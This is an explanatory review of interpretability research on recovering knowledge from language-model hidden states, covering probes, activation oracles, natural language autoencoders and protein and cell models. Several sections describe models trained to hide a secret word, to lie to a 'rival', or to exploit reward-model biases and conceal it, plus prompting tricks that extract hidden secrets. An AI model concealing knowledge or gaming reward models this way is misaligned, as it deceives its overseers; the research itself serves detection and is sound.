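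Part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question and could have learned which sorts of answer tend to be right. The external scores had no such training. The practical gain was also modest, as using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the missing correct answers to the list would have raised it to 32 percent, but that requires already knowing them.

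### A verdict on the wrong side of a threshold

Villuri and colleagues questioned whether finding such knowledge requires access to hidden states. They asked a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from valid ones by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96 on patterns of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

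Some of that signal came from the conclusions themselves, because a sentence with a stray "not" often sounds implausible. A probe trained on hidden states for the conclusion without its premises still reached an AUC of 0.82. But when the false conclusion used the same words in different roles, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the network had evidently compared the conclusion with the premises.

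The model's choice depends on the margin between its raw scores for the two words,

m = score of YES − score of NO,

and the model answers YES if m is above zero. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 cases, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. Most of what the probe could read had therefore reached the model's output, where the fixed threshold at zero hid it. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold, about 2.9, using 29 patterns of argument at a time and testing on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent.

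Setting the threshold so that half of the answers were YES worked equally well, but this requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to 81 percent, mainly by bringing the margins back to around zero. The right threshold depends on the prompt's wording, so users would have to re-estimate it for each new wording.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

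When a model's answers carry no information, the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a probe together distinguish three situations, which Villuri and colleagues call regimes. Suppose a model judges two valid and two invalid conclusions and answers YES to all four:

| Regime | Margins, valid | Margins, invalid | Probe scores, valid | Probe scores, invalid | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | Accuracy with the best threshold on the margin |
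|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Concealed | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Absent | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the miscalibrated case, moving the threshold from 0 to 3 corrects every answer without examining the hidden states. In the concealed case, the margins are the same for valid and invalid conclusions, so no threshold helps, but a linear probe on the hidden states still separates them. ("Concealed" does not imply intent.) In the absent case, neither the output nor the probe separates them, though the network might still contain the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

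Real results fall between these cases. The 0.6-billion-weight model was mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part, the difference between 0.89 and 0.96. In the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions, the margin's AUC was 0.98 and the probe's was 0.99, so almost nothing was concealed. A second task asked where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the small model's margin reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the answer was essentially absent. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70.

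Outputs can also fail in other ways. Of the 1,200 replies from the model with 8 billion weights, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES or NO, the margin of the model with 4 billion weights had an AUC as low as 0.03. The ranking was then almost perfectly reversed, which moving a threshold cannot fix.

### From logic problems to recalled facts

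Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their prompts also contain all the information needed to solve the logic problems, whereas a model has to draw on its weights to recall a person's spouse or a product's manufacturer.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40 percent gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their K compares the scores of answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score leaves those comparisons unchanged. The probe also beat one of their external scores, the probability of replying "True", which is closely related to the YES–NO margin. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states had an advantage on factual questions but not in mathematics, which is another reason to expect recall to behave differently. Villuri and colleagues' result still shows that a wrong answer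 is poor evidence of hidden knowledge until someone has checked the output scores.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied factual recall in eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the middle layers distinguished the first token of the right answer from the first tokens of other answers of the same kind. They used three methods, including the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to an earlier hidden state. Depending on the model and the method, the right token was readable in 23 to 43 percent of failures, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of failures, so whether a fact the model failed to recall counts as present depends heavily on the method.

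A single new threshold cannot repair these failures, because the right answer competes with a different wrong answer in each question. Ruscio and Thompson changed the final hidden state so that it favoured the right token as strongly as in a typical correct answer. This corrected the first token in 83 to 92 percent of failures, but the full answer was then correct in only 30 to 38 percent of cases. The edit also requires knowing the right answer in advance. Removing the direction associated with common words does not require this knowledge, but it corrected at most about 5 percent.

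Larger models can also fail to give answers that probes can read. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models with up to 72 billion weights on 80 questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the correct answer, meaning the one the prompt supported, at least 97 percent of the time, while the models themselves answered correctly 35 to 53 percent of the time. An accuracy near 50 percent is compatible with both miscalibration and concealment, and these answers, too, came from the prompt rather than from pretraining. Outsiders cannot run such tests on the leading commercial models because they cannot record the models' hidden states.

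### Information that the model uses

A probe shows that information can be decoded from a hidden state, but the rest of the network may ignore it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers often delete the direction that the probe found. With w scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

while the model runs, and see whether its answers get worse.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a hidden state of two numbers to show why this test can mislead. Suppose the state contains the same property y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The model fails if later layers use the first copy, but its output doesn't change if they use the second. Either way, a new probe can still read y from the second copy, so the deletion did not remove the information. In small networks trained to track brackets and sequences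 of bits, Jiang found that a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy after such a deletion.

A better test, which goes back to earlier work on "amnesic probing", deletes everything that linear probes can find:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction from the recorded hidden states.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
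3. Delete all these directions while the model runs, and measure how much worse it does its task.
4. Delete the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

Jiang fine-tuned two small pretrained models and found that deleting the probes' directions removed 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy on the task, while deleting random directions removed less than 3 percent. Deleting the property did the most damage at a different layer from the one where it was easiest to read. A property stored in a non-linear form could survive this procedure, and the deleted directions may also carry other information that the model needs.

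Instead of deleting information, researchers can add or exchange it. When Ding and Zhang deleted one direction that carried the answers to their causal questions, the difference between the model's predictions for two opposite questions shrank by 96 percent. Deleting a random direction had almost no effect. Yet changing the value along the original direction did not reliably change the model's answers. Copying the entire hidden state from a matched question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers, but this also copies everything else the state contains about that question.

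Ruscio and Thompson used a more specific test for recalled facts. They took facts that a model gave correctly under one prompt format but missed under another, then copied a late hidden state from the successful run into the failing one. This restored the first token of the answer in 56 to 89 percent of cases. Copying a hidden state from a successful run on a different fact restored it in at most 12 percent, so the later layers were using information specific to the fact.

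Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes on the hidden states of models working on mathematics problems, some of which had no solution. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable and the other whether the model would treat it as solvable. Hints that a problem might be unsolvable mainly changed the second probe's prediction. In the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, one such hint changed only the second probe's prediction in 35 percent of cases and only the first probe's in 7 percent. Adding the probes' directions to the hidden states made models more likely to answer that a problem had no solution.

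Xiros and colleagues also take the fairly large angles between the two probes' directions as a sign that the model represents solvability and its own verdict separately. The angles alone are weak evidence, because two probes can read the same property along directions at right angles to each other. In Jiang's example, this would happen if one probe read the first number and the other read the second.

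### When nobody has the label

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the labelled examples, and two different properties can produce identical labels. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and to give a rival the opposite value. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its scores were almost perfectly reversed. With allies, the true value and the answer the model was supposed to give are always the same, so the training data could not determine which of them the probe would learn. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, each labelled with the true value, had an AUC of 1.000.

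In science, "true" and "what the reference works state" give the same labels for nearly every settled question, so a probe trained on those questions could be reading either. The two differ only where the reference works are wrong or silent. Labels from those cases would distinguish them, as the rival conversations did for Jayabahu, but nobody has such labels for an open question. CCS trains a probe without labels, but then nothing guarantees that the probe reads truth.

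Using a probe on open questions also assumes that it still works on material unlike its training examples. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better transfer. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, and a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. But probes trained on some kinds of lying failed on ordinary truths, with an AUC of 0.28 in one case, and the combined probe needed labels from every kind.

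The hidden states themselves may separate true from false less clearly when the text is unusual. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, odd word order, negation and translation, and trained new probes on the altered versions. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones less well as the probability the model assigned to the wording fell. A model may well also assign low probability to a correct statement of a new discovery.

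Suppose a probe trained on known semiconductors gives a high score to a model's proposed band gap for a compound nobody has made. The score may be a good reason to make that compound before other candidates, but only a measurement or an independent calculation can show whether the value is right.

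## Translating hidden states into words

A linear probe tests for one property, which researchers must choose before training it. Some researchers instead train language models to take in hidden states and describe their contents in ordinary sentences. These models can answer questions that the researchers did not anticipate. But their answers are fluent whether or not they are right, and because the models are themselves pretrained, a correct answer may come from their own weights rather than from the hidden states.

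### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build theirs from a copy of the model they want to read, called the target, and train only small added matrices. They query it as follows:

1. Run the target on some text and record its hidden states at one layer, for one or more positions.
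2. Give the oracle a prompt that names the layer, contains one placeholder token for each recorded state, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. As the oracle processes each placeholder, add the recorded state v to the oracle's own hidden state h, just after its second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h, which suits the oracle. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), the oracle continues with (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The result would be the same if v were (0, 1000).

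The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about instructions the target has received, and in others it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In most, it predicts the tokens just before or after the recorded states, which requires no labels. The oracle is trained only on hidden states from the original target, but it can also read those of fine-tuned copies. Researchers can therefore plant a piece of knowledge in a copy and test whether the oracle finds it.

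### A word the model never says

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted a secret word, such as "gold", in a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 300 conversations in which it gives hints and a user guesses. The word never appears in these conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints. Other examples trained it not to reveal the word, and a much larger amount of unrelated chat kept the game from leaving an unrealistically obvious mark on its hidden states. When asked for hints about a word of its choice, the model hinted at the secret one about as consistently as an ordinary model given the word in its prompt.

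The researchers then tried several ways to extract the secret and passed the results to a smaller model, which had one guess. Simple prompting worked best. One method started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. Another had the model write the user's next line, on the theory that secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant's role. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which need access to the hidden states, helped less. In an earlier experiment, however, reported in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the logit lens gave the secret word, "smile", a high probability around layers 30 to 37 while the model wrote hints that never contained it.

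Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that hid a secret word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. It outperformed the earlier internal methods on all three, naming the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best of those methods. But simple prompting outperformed the oracle on one of the three. Prompting is the more important comparison because it needs neither a trained reader nor access to the network.

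### Correct answers and confident ones

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if users could tell which answers were correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on four oracles. Each method was tested on each oracle with 6,000 samples, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target and 3 questions to the oracle. The hidden states were recorded before the target had written any hint. Without those states, the oracle's input would be the same for every secret, so it could be right at most one time in twenty.

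| Oracle | Correct when writing freely | Correct when choosing among the 20 words | AUC of the confidence it states | AUC of the chosen word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |

Here the AUC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The confidence number in an oracle's written output is useless, as the Gemma-2 oracle gave 100 almost every time. Computing the probability the oracle assigns to each candidate word and taking the highest works much better. Nearly all the wrong free answers were empty or generic words like "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the right word still ranked first among the 20 candidates. The output probabilities therefore contained more information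 than the written answer, as with Villuri and colleagues' misplaced thresholds.

Someone looking for unknown knowledge has no list of candidates, so the next best method is to ask the oracle the same question many times, with some randomness, and count how often its answers agree. For a model whose secret word was "blue", one oracle's stated confidence was 100 percent for both a right and a wrong answer, but 75 percent of its samples gave the right one and only 10 percent gave the wrong one. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. This raised accuracy on secret words from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but discarded four fifths of the cases. The filter checks only consistency, so a mistake that the oracle makes every time would pass.

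### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles were worse at reading a secret-keeping model when they had been trained on that model's hidden states. In their clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the exact secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret managed 71 percent, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 percent. These scores are probably higher than in the other studies because the targets were trained only on the game and some of the hidden states came from the hints. When a target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

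The information still reached the oracle. Probes on the oracle's hidden states identified the secret word far more often than chance, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again. The oracle plausibly learns to ignore the word because it affects all the hidden states in training but is never the answer to a training question. If so, an oracle could learn to ignore anything that is always present in a model's hidden states, and its failure to mention something is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words.

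### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives one hidden state h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Both start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training lowers the average of

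‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt state. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

In early runs, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The team now first fine-tunes both models on text by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from this style.

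The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning.

A high score shows that the description carries information about that hidden state. However, the two models could have developed a private code that conveys the information through something other than what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so such a code is unlikely.

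Good reconstruction also doesn't prove the description is true. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such an error can still help the reconstructor by pointing to the right subject. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject harmed it more than deleting unrelated false claims.

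True information, on the other hand, can go unrewarded. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely hidden states, which are arrows of length 1 pointing right, left, up and down. Without a description, the reconstructor might guess "right". Its squared error is then 0 if the arrow points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, for an average of 2. If the description correctly says "horizontal", only right and left remain, and the same guess has an error of 0 or 4. The average is still 2, so the description gets no reward even though it rules out half the possibilities.

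#### Confabulation

Confabulation means making up details that fit the context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it at a substantial and roughly constant rate throughout training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. For the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims were contradicted or unsupported by the target's input text. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name, and the description included three other names that were made up.

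The same descriptions were informative enough that another language model, given only the description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. The invented names also correctly indicate that the passage is about somebody's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions.

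Lek and colleagues reduced confabulation by changing the reconstructor's task. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the hidden state and has to remove the noise. If the noisy arrow lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to show that the original pointed right, so it earns a reward. Unsupported claims fell from 78–84 percent to 61–73 percent, and the descriptions remained about as useful as before.

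These percentages are a poor measure of error for studying pretraining knowledge. If the target has read only the words "gallium arsenide" and the description mentions a band gap of 1.42 eV, the claim counts as unsupported, even if the hidden state contains the number. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* makes the related point that even an implausible description cannot be ruled out as a true account of the computation.

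### The reader's own knowledge

A harder problem is telling whether the verbalizer read the 1.42 eV in the same description from the hidden state, or recognised only the compound's name and supplied the number from its own pretraining. An activation oracle could also supply the number this way. Verbalizers and activation oracles are usually copies of the target model and have absorbed the same facts, so a correct answer does not show where the number came from.

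Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used several controls to separate them. They tested two older methods: Patchscopes, which inserts hidden states into a copy of the target model that has had no further training, and a trained reader that was a forerunner of the activation oracle.

- **Text without hidden states.** They gave a model the original text and the question, but no hidden states. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3 averaged 64 percent this way, exactly the same as the trained reader and well above Patchscopes at 38 percent.
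- **Reconstructed text.** They trained another model to recover the input text from the hidden states, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This matched the trained reader on most of the tasks, so the reader could have succeeded simply by working out what the target had read.
- **Facts that only the target has.** They fine-tuned the target on invented people with invented attributes. Neither method got a single answer right. When the attributes were real but randomly assigned, the readers' answers fitted stereotypes about the names better than they fitted what the target had learned.
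- **Facts that only the reader has.** They trained the reader on the invented people instead. The trained reader then gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, about people the target had never encountered. Each attribute had at most about ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of this.

Activation oracles do somewhat better on the third test. Karvonen and colleagues taught target models randomly assigned facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the hidden states from the sentence "My name is [name]". Oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles had never learned these facts, so part of what they reported came from the target. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant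 Tasks* reports that many of the oracles' apparent successes on other tasks come from reconstructing nearby text.

Changing the hidden state is a further control that also tests whether the target uses the information. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the target's hidden state. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house". So the description had identified something that affected the next line, though this example concerns a plan rather than a stored fact.

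### From a planted secret to pretraining

The secret-word test controls for the reader's own knowledge, because the reader could not already know which word the researchers chose. Success proves that hidden states can carry knowledge a model does not state, and that a reader can put it into words. But the success rates are weak evidence of how well a reader can recover knowledge from pretraining. A secret-word model has one secret, which is relevant to nearly every turn of the game, while a pretrained model holds millions of facts, each of which probably affects the hidden states only when its subject comes up. Some oracles found facts about the invented people, which are closer to ordinary knowledge, harder to read than the secret words. The planted knowledge was also fragile, since the targets answered over 80 percent of open questions about these people but did little better than chance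 on yes-or-no versions.

One of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to pretraining. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An NLA trained only on generic text sometimes produced descriptions that named the study. But its verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights also contained knowledge of the study. The descriptions therefore show that the altered Haiku's weights contain this knowledge, since the verbalizer inherited it from them, but not that the hidden state contained it at that moment or that Haiku used it in its answer.

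Readers work badly across model families, so using a reader with different pretraining is a poor remedy. Li and colleagues' trained reader answered 79 percent of the currency questions when Llama 3 read its own hidden states, and none when Ministral read them. An earlier version of the same model is a better candidate. Researchers could continue the model's pretraining with new facts scattered through a large amount of ordinary text, then read the resulting hidden states with an oracle built from the earlier version. That oracle would not have been trained on the new facts, and oracles and NLAs already transfer to fine-tuned copies. The experiment would still test only facts that people can write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in hidden states may be impossible for a model to put into words, and a scientific regularity that nobody has yet described could be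 one example.

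## What interpretability finds inside scientific models

A model trained only on protein sequences or gene measurements cannot describe its hidden states in words. Researchers study such models mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders, and compare the results with databases of established science. This has worked best for proteins, because biologists have catalogued many of their parts.

### Matching protein features to known biology

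A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A protein language model treats each residue as a token. ESM-2, a widely studied example, was trained to predict residues hidden from natural sequences. Its training data did not label which residues bind metals or where an enzyme's active site is.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 with 8 million weights. Each autoencoder expands a hidden state of 320 numbers into about 10,000 features. The researchers compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database whose curators label binding sites, short sequence patterns called motifs, and domains, which are larger parts that fold as a unit.

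To score a match, they treat a feature as active above some threshold. Precision, P, is the share of its active residues that have the label, and recall, R, is the share of labelled residues it finds. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

One feature was active at only two positions in the main domain of tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes. It was never active elsewhere in the test proteins, so its precision was 1. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 was 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1.

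This rule is fair to features that are narrower than the labels, but it raises scores considerably. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score for Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Their features matched 53 percent of concepts with an F1 of at least 0.5 when they counted recall over whole molecular complexes, and 29 percent when they counted it residue by residue. A perfect score under the lenient rule also doesn't explain what is special about the two positions in the recombinase.

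In ESM-2, up to 2,548 autoencoder features per layer matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered 143 concepts and the neurons 15, as expected if the network stores concepts in superposition. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so those matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned. Hundreds of features still matched single amino acids, however, which means that a feature that detects glycine is not evidence of learning.

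Findings about protein families need a similar control. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes another sparse autoencoder study, in which family was among the properties that features most often encoded. But members of a family tend to contain similar proportions of each amino acid. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* tested four models on six families and found that hidden states separated the families about as well after each protein's residues were shuffled as before. A model can therefore group proteins by family without recognising any motif.

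Probes show roughly where this knowledge sits. Whitfield, Marty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Dissection of Concept Acquisition in Different Families of Protein Language Models*, examined 22 concepts layer by layer in eight models. Early layers best captured chemical properties and short motifs, middle layers whole domains, and later layers local folding patterns. How readable the concepts were depended more on the amount of training data and computation than on the number of weights. Factual recall in language models, by contrast, depends heavily on size, perhaps because thousands of unrelated facts take more room to store than a pattern shared by thousands of proteins.

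### Features without a label

Swiss-Prot concepts account for less than 20 percent of Simon and Zou's features. The others could represent undiscovered biology, known biology that nobody has entered in the database, or nothing in particular. Databases cover some areas sparsely. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main catalogue of short motifs in plants, animals and fungi had only about 350 entries in 2025. In Boltz-2, most of the features that best predicted how tightly a small molecule binds were active on the molecule itself. Migliorini and colleagues had almost no annotations for these molecules, so they could not name those features.

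Language models can suggest descriptions for such features. Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a feature after showing it 40 proteins on which the feature was active to varying degrees, along with their database entries. The model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

Candido, Hayes and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. Their model, ESMC, learned from about 2.8 billion sequences. The team broke its hidden states into about 16,000 features and had AI agents describe each one by relating it to protein databases, according to *A world model of protein biology*, published by Biohub, the research organisation behind the model. The researchers chose the number of features, so it does not measure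 how many concepts the model has learned. A small dictionary of features may have one for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops (Biohub, *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*).

Descriptions can also sound more specific than the evidence supports. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) showed a language model four protein fragments on which a feature was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A simple rule that used only which amino acids were highlighted scored 36 percent. The language model had mostly relied on whether the amino acids were the same.

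Jedryszek and Crook then turned the descriptions of the 17 features that passed this test into predictions. For instance, a feature that detects zinc-binding residues should be active at annotated zinc sites more often than chance. The measured enrichment depends on which residues the zinc sites are compared with. Suppose that cysteine and histidine make up 4 percent of all residues and form all the zinc sites. A feature that is active on cysteines and histidines at random would then look 25 times enriched for zinc compared with all residues, but not enriched compared with other cysteines and histidines. They used the second, stricter comparison. Every claim about the type of amino acid held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its surroundings did. Four zinc features passed, with 6- to 13-fold enrichment.

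When a feature is active where the database has no label, the label may be missing from the database. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a position in the Nudix box, a motif found in a group of enzymes. It was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot didn't list the motif, but a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif is there. Another feature suggested binding sites in enzymes that had none annotated, though Simon and Zou note that these still need checking.

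Models of DNA are harder to study in this way. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain that evolution preserves the effect of regulatory DNA, which controls when genes are active, more than its exact sequence. Many different sequences can have the same effect, and the few letters that matter are surrounded by many that don't. A model that learns by predicting DNA letters is therefore trained mostly to predict the surrounding letters. Nagai and colleagues add that a single feature in a sparse autoencoder often represents a fragment of a biological concept or a mixture of several.

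### Cell models and the perturbation test

Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of how strongly individual cells express, or activate, each of their genes. Geneformer represents a cell as a list of genes ranked by expression, and scGPT uses the expression values themselves. Each learned from roughly 30 million cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models. This produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

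To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped with gene sets in five databases more than expected by chance. For example, if 200 of 20,000 genes belong to a pathway, 20 random genes will include 0.2 of them on average, so an overlap of five genes would be a clear match. Depending on the layer, 45 to 59 percent of Geneformer's features and 29 to 34 percent of scGPT's matched at least one set. Geneformer's early layers had features for basic processes such as cell division and DNA repair. Features in later layers more often concerned the coordination of whole cells, such as how they specialise.

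Kendiukhov trained autoencoders on Geneformer's 18 layers, having set the number of features in each layer at four per dimension of the hidden state. Kendiukhov concludes that the model packs over 70 concepts into each dimension, but this figure adds up the features of all 18 layers.

In Geneformer, the labels predicted what the features do. Kendiukhov switched off 50 labelled features in layer 11, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output changed for each gene. The change was typically 2.4 times as large for genes in the feature's labelled set as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was about 1, but that test was not fair because Kendiukhov had not kept the original expression values and had to give every gene the same value.

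The main experiment tested whether Geneformer's features reflect gene regulation. Kendiukhov used existing data on leukaemia cells in which researchers had silenced one gene at a time, and chose 100 of the silenced genes. Of these, 48 code for transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and whose targets are partly known. Silencing a gene significantly changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. If the features encoded regulation, silencing a transcription factor should change features that involve its known targets. This happened for only 3 of the 48 factors, or 6.2 percent, while Kendiukhov had set 30 percent as the threshold for success.

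The leukaemia cells might have been too uniform for the autoencoder to learn regulatory features, so Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture of leukaemia, immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best layer, 5 of the 48 factors now passed, or 10.4 percent. The three factors that had passed before all failed this time, so even these few successes may be partly chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself. The second experiment makes the choice of cells an unlikely explanation, but the test has other weaknesses. The list of known targets covers only a fraction of real regulatory links, and silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which leaves little to compare with the list. Kendiukhov also didn't run this test on scGPT. The result is good evidence that these features don't provide a usable map of regulation, but weaker evidence that Geneformer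 contains no regulatory knowledge in any form.

### Why co-expression is not regulation

Genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together across cells. One gene regulates another if changing the first changes the second. A model can learn co-expression perfectly and still be wrong about regulation, as a case with two genes makes clear. Measure every quantity as a deviation from its average, and suppose that a transcription factor R switches on both A and B:

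A = R + noise

B = R + noise,

where R and the two noise terms are independent and each have variance 1. A and B then have variance 2 and covariance 1, and the best estimate of B from A is A/2. Now suppose instead that there is no R, that A has variance 2 for other reasons, and that A regulates B:

B = A/2 + noise, with noise of variance 1.5.

The variance of B is ¼ × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and its covariance with A is ½ × 2 = 1, as before. If all the quantities follow bell curves, measurements of A and B in undisturbed cells have the same distribution in both cases. A model that learns to fill in B from A therefore reaches the same loss in both, even though silencing A lowers B only in the second case.

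Measuring R as well would settle this small example. But in real cells, thousands of genes vary together, and a transcription factor's activity doesn't always show in the expression of its gene. Experiments that silence genes supply the missing information directly, and Kendiukhov suggests using their data in pretraining.

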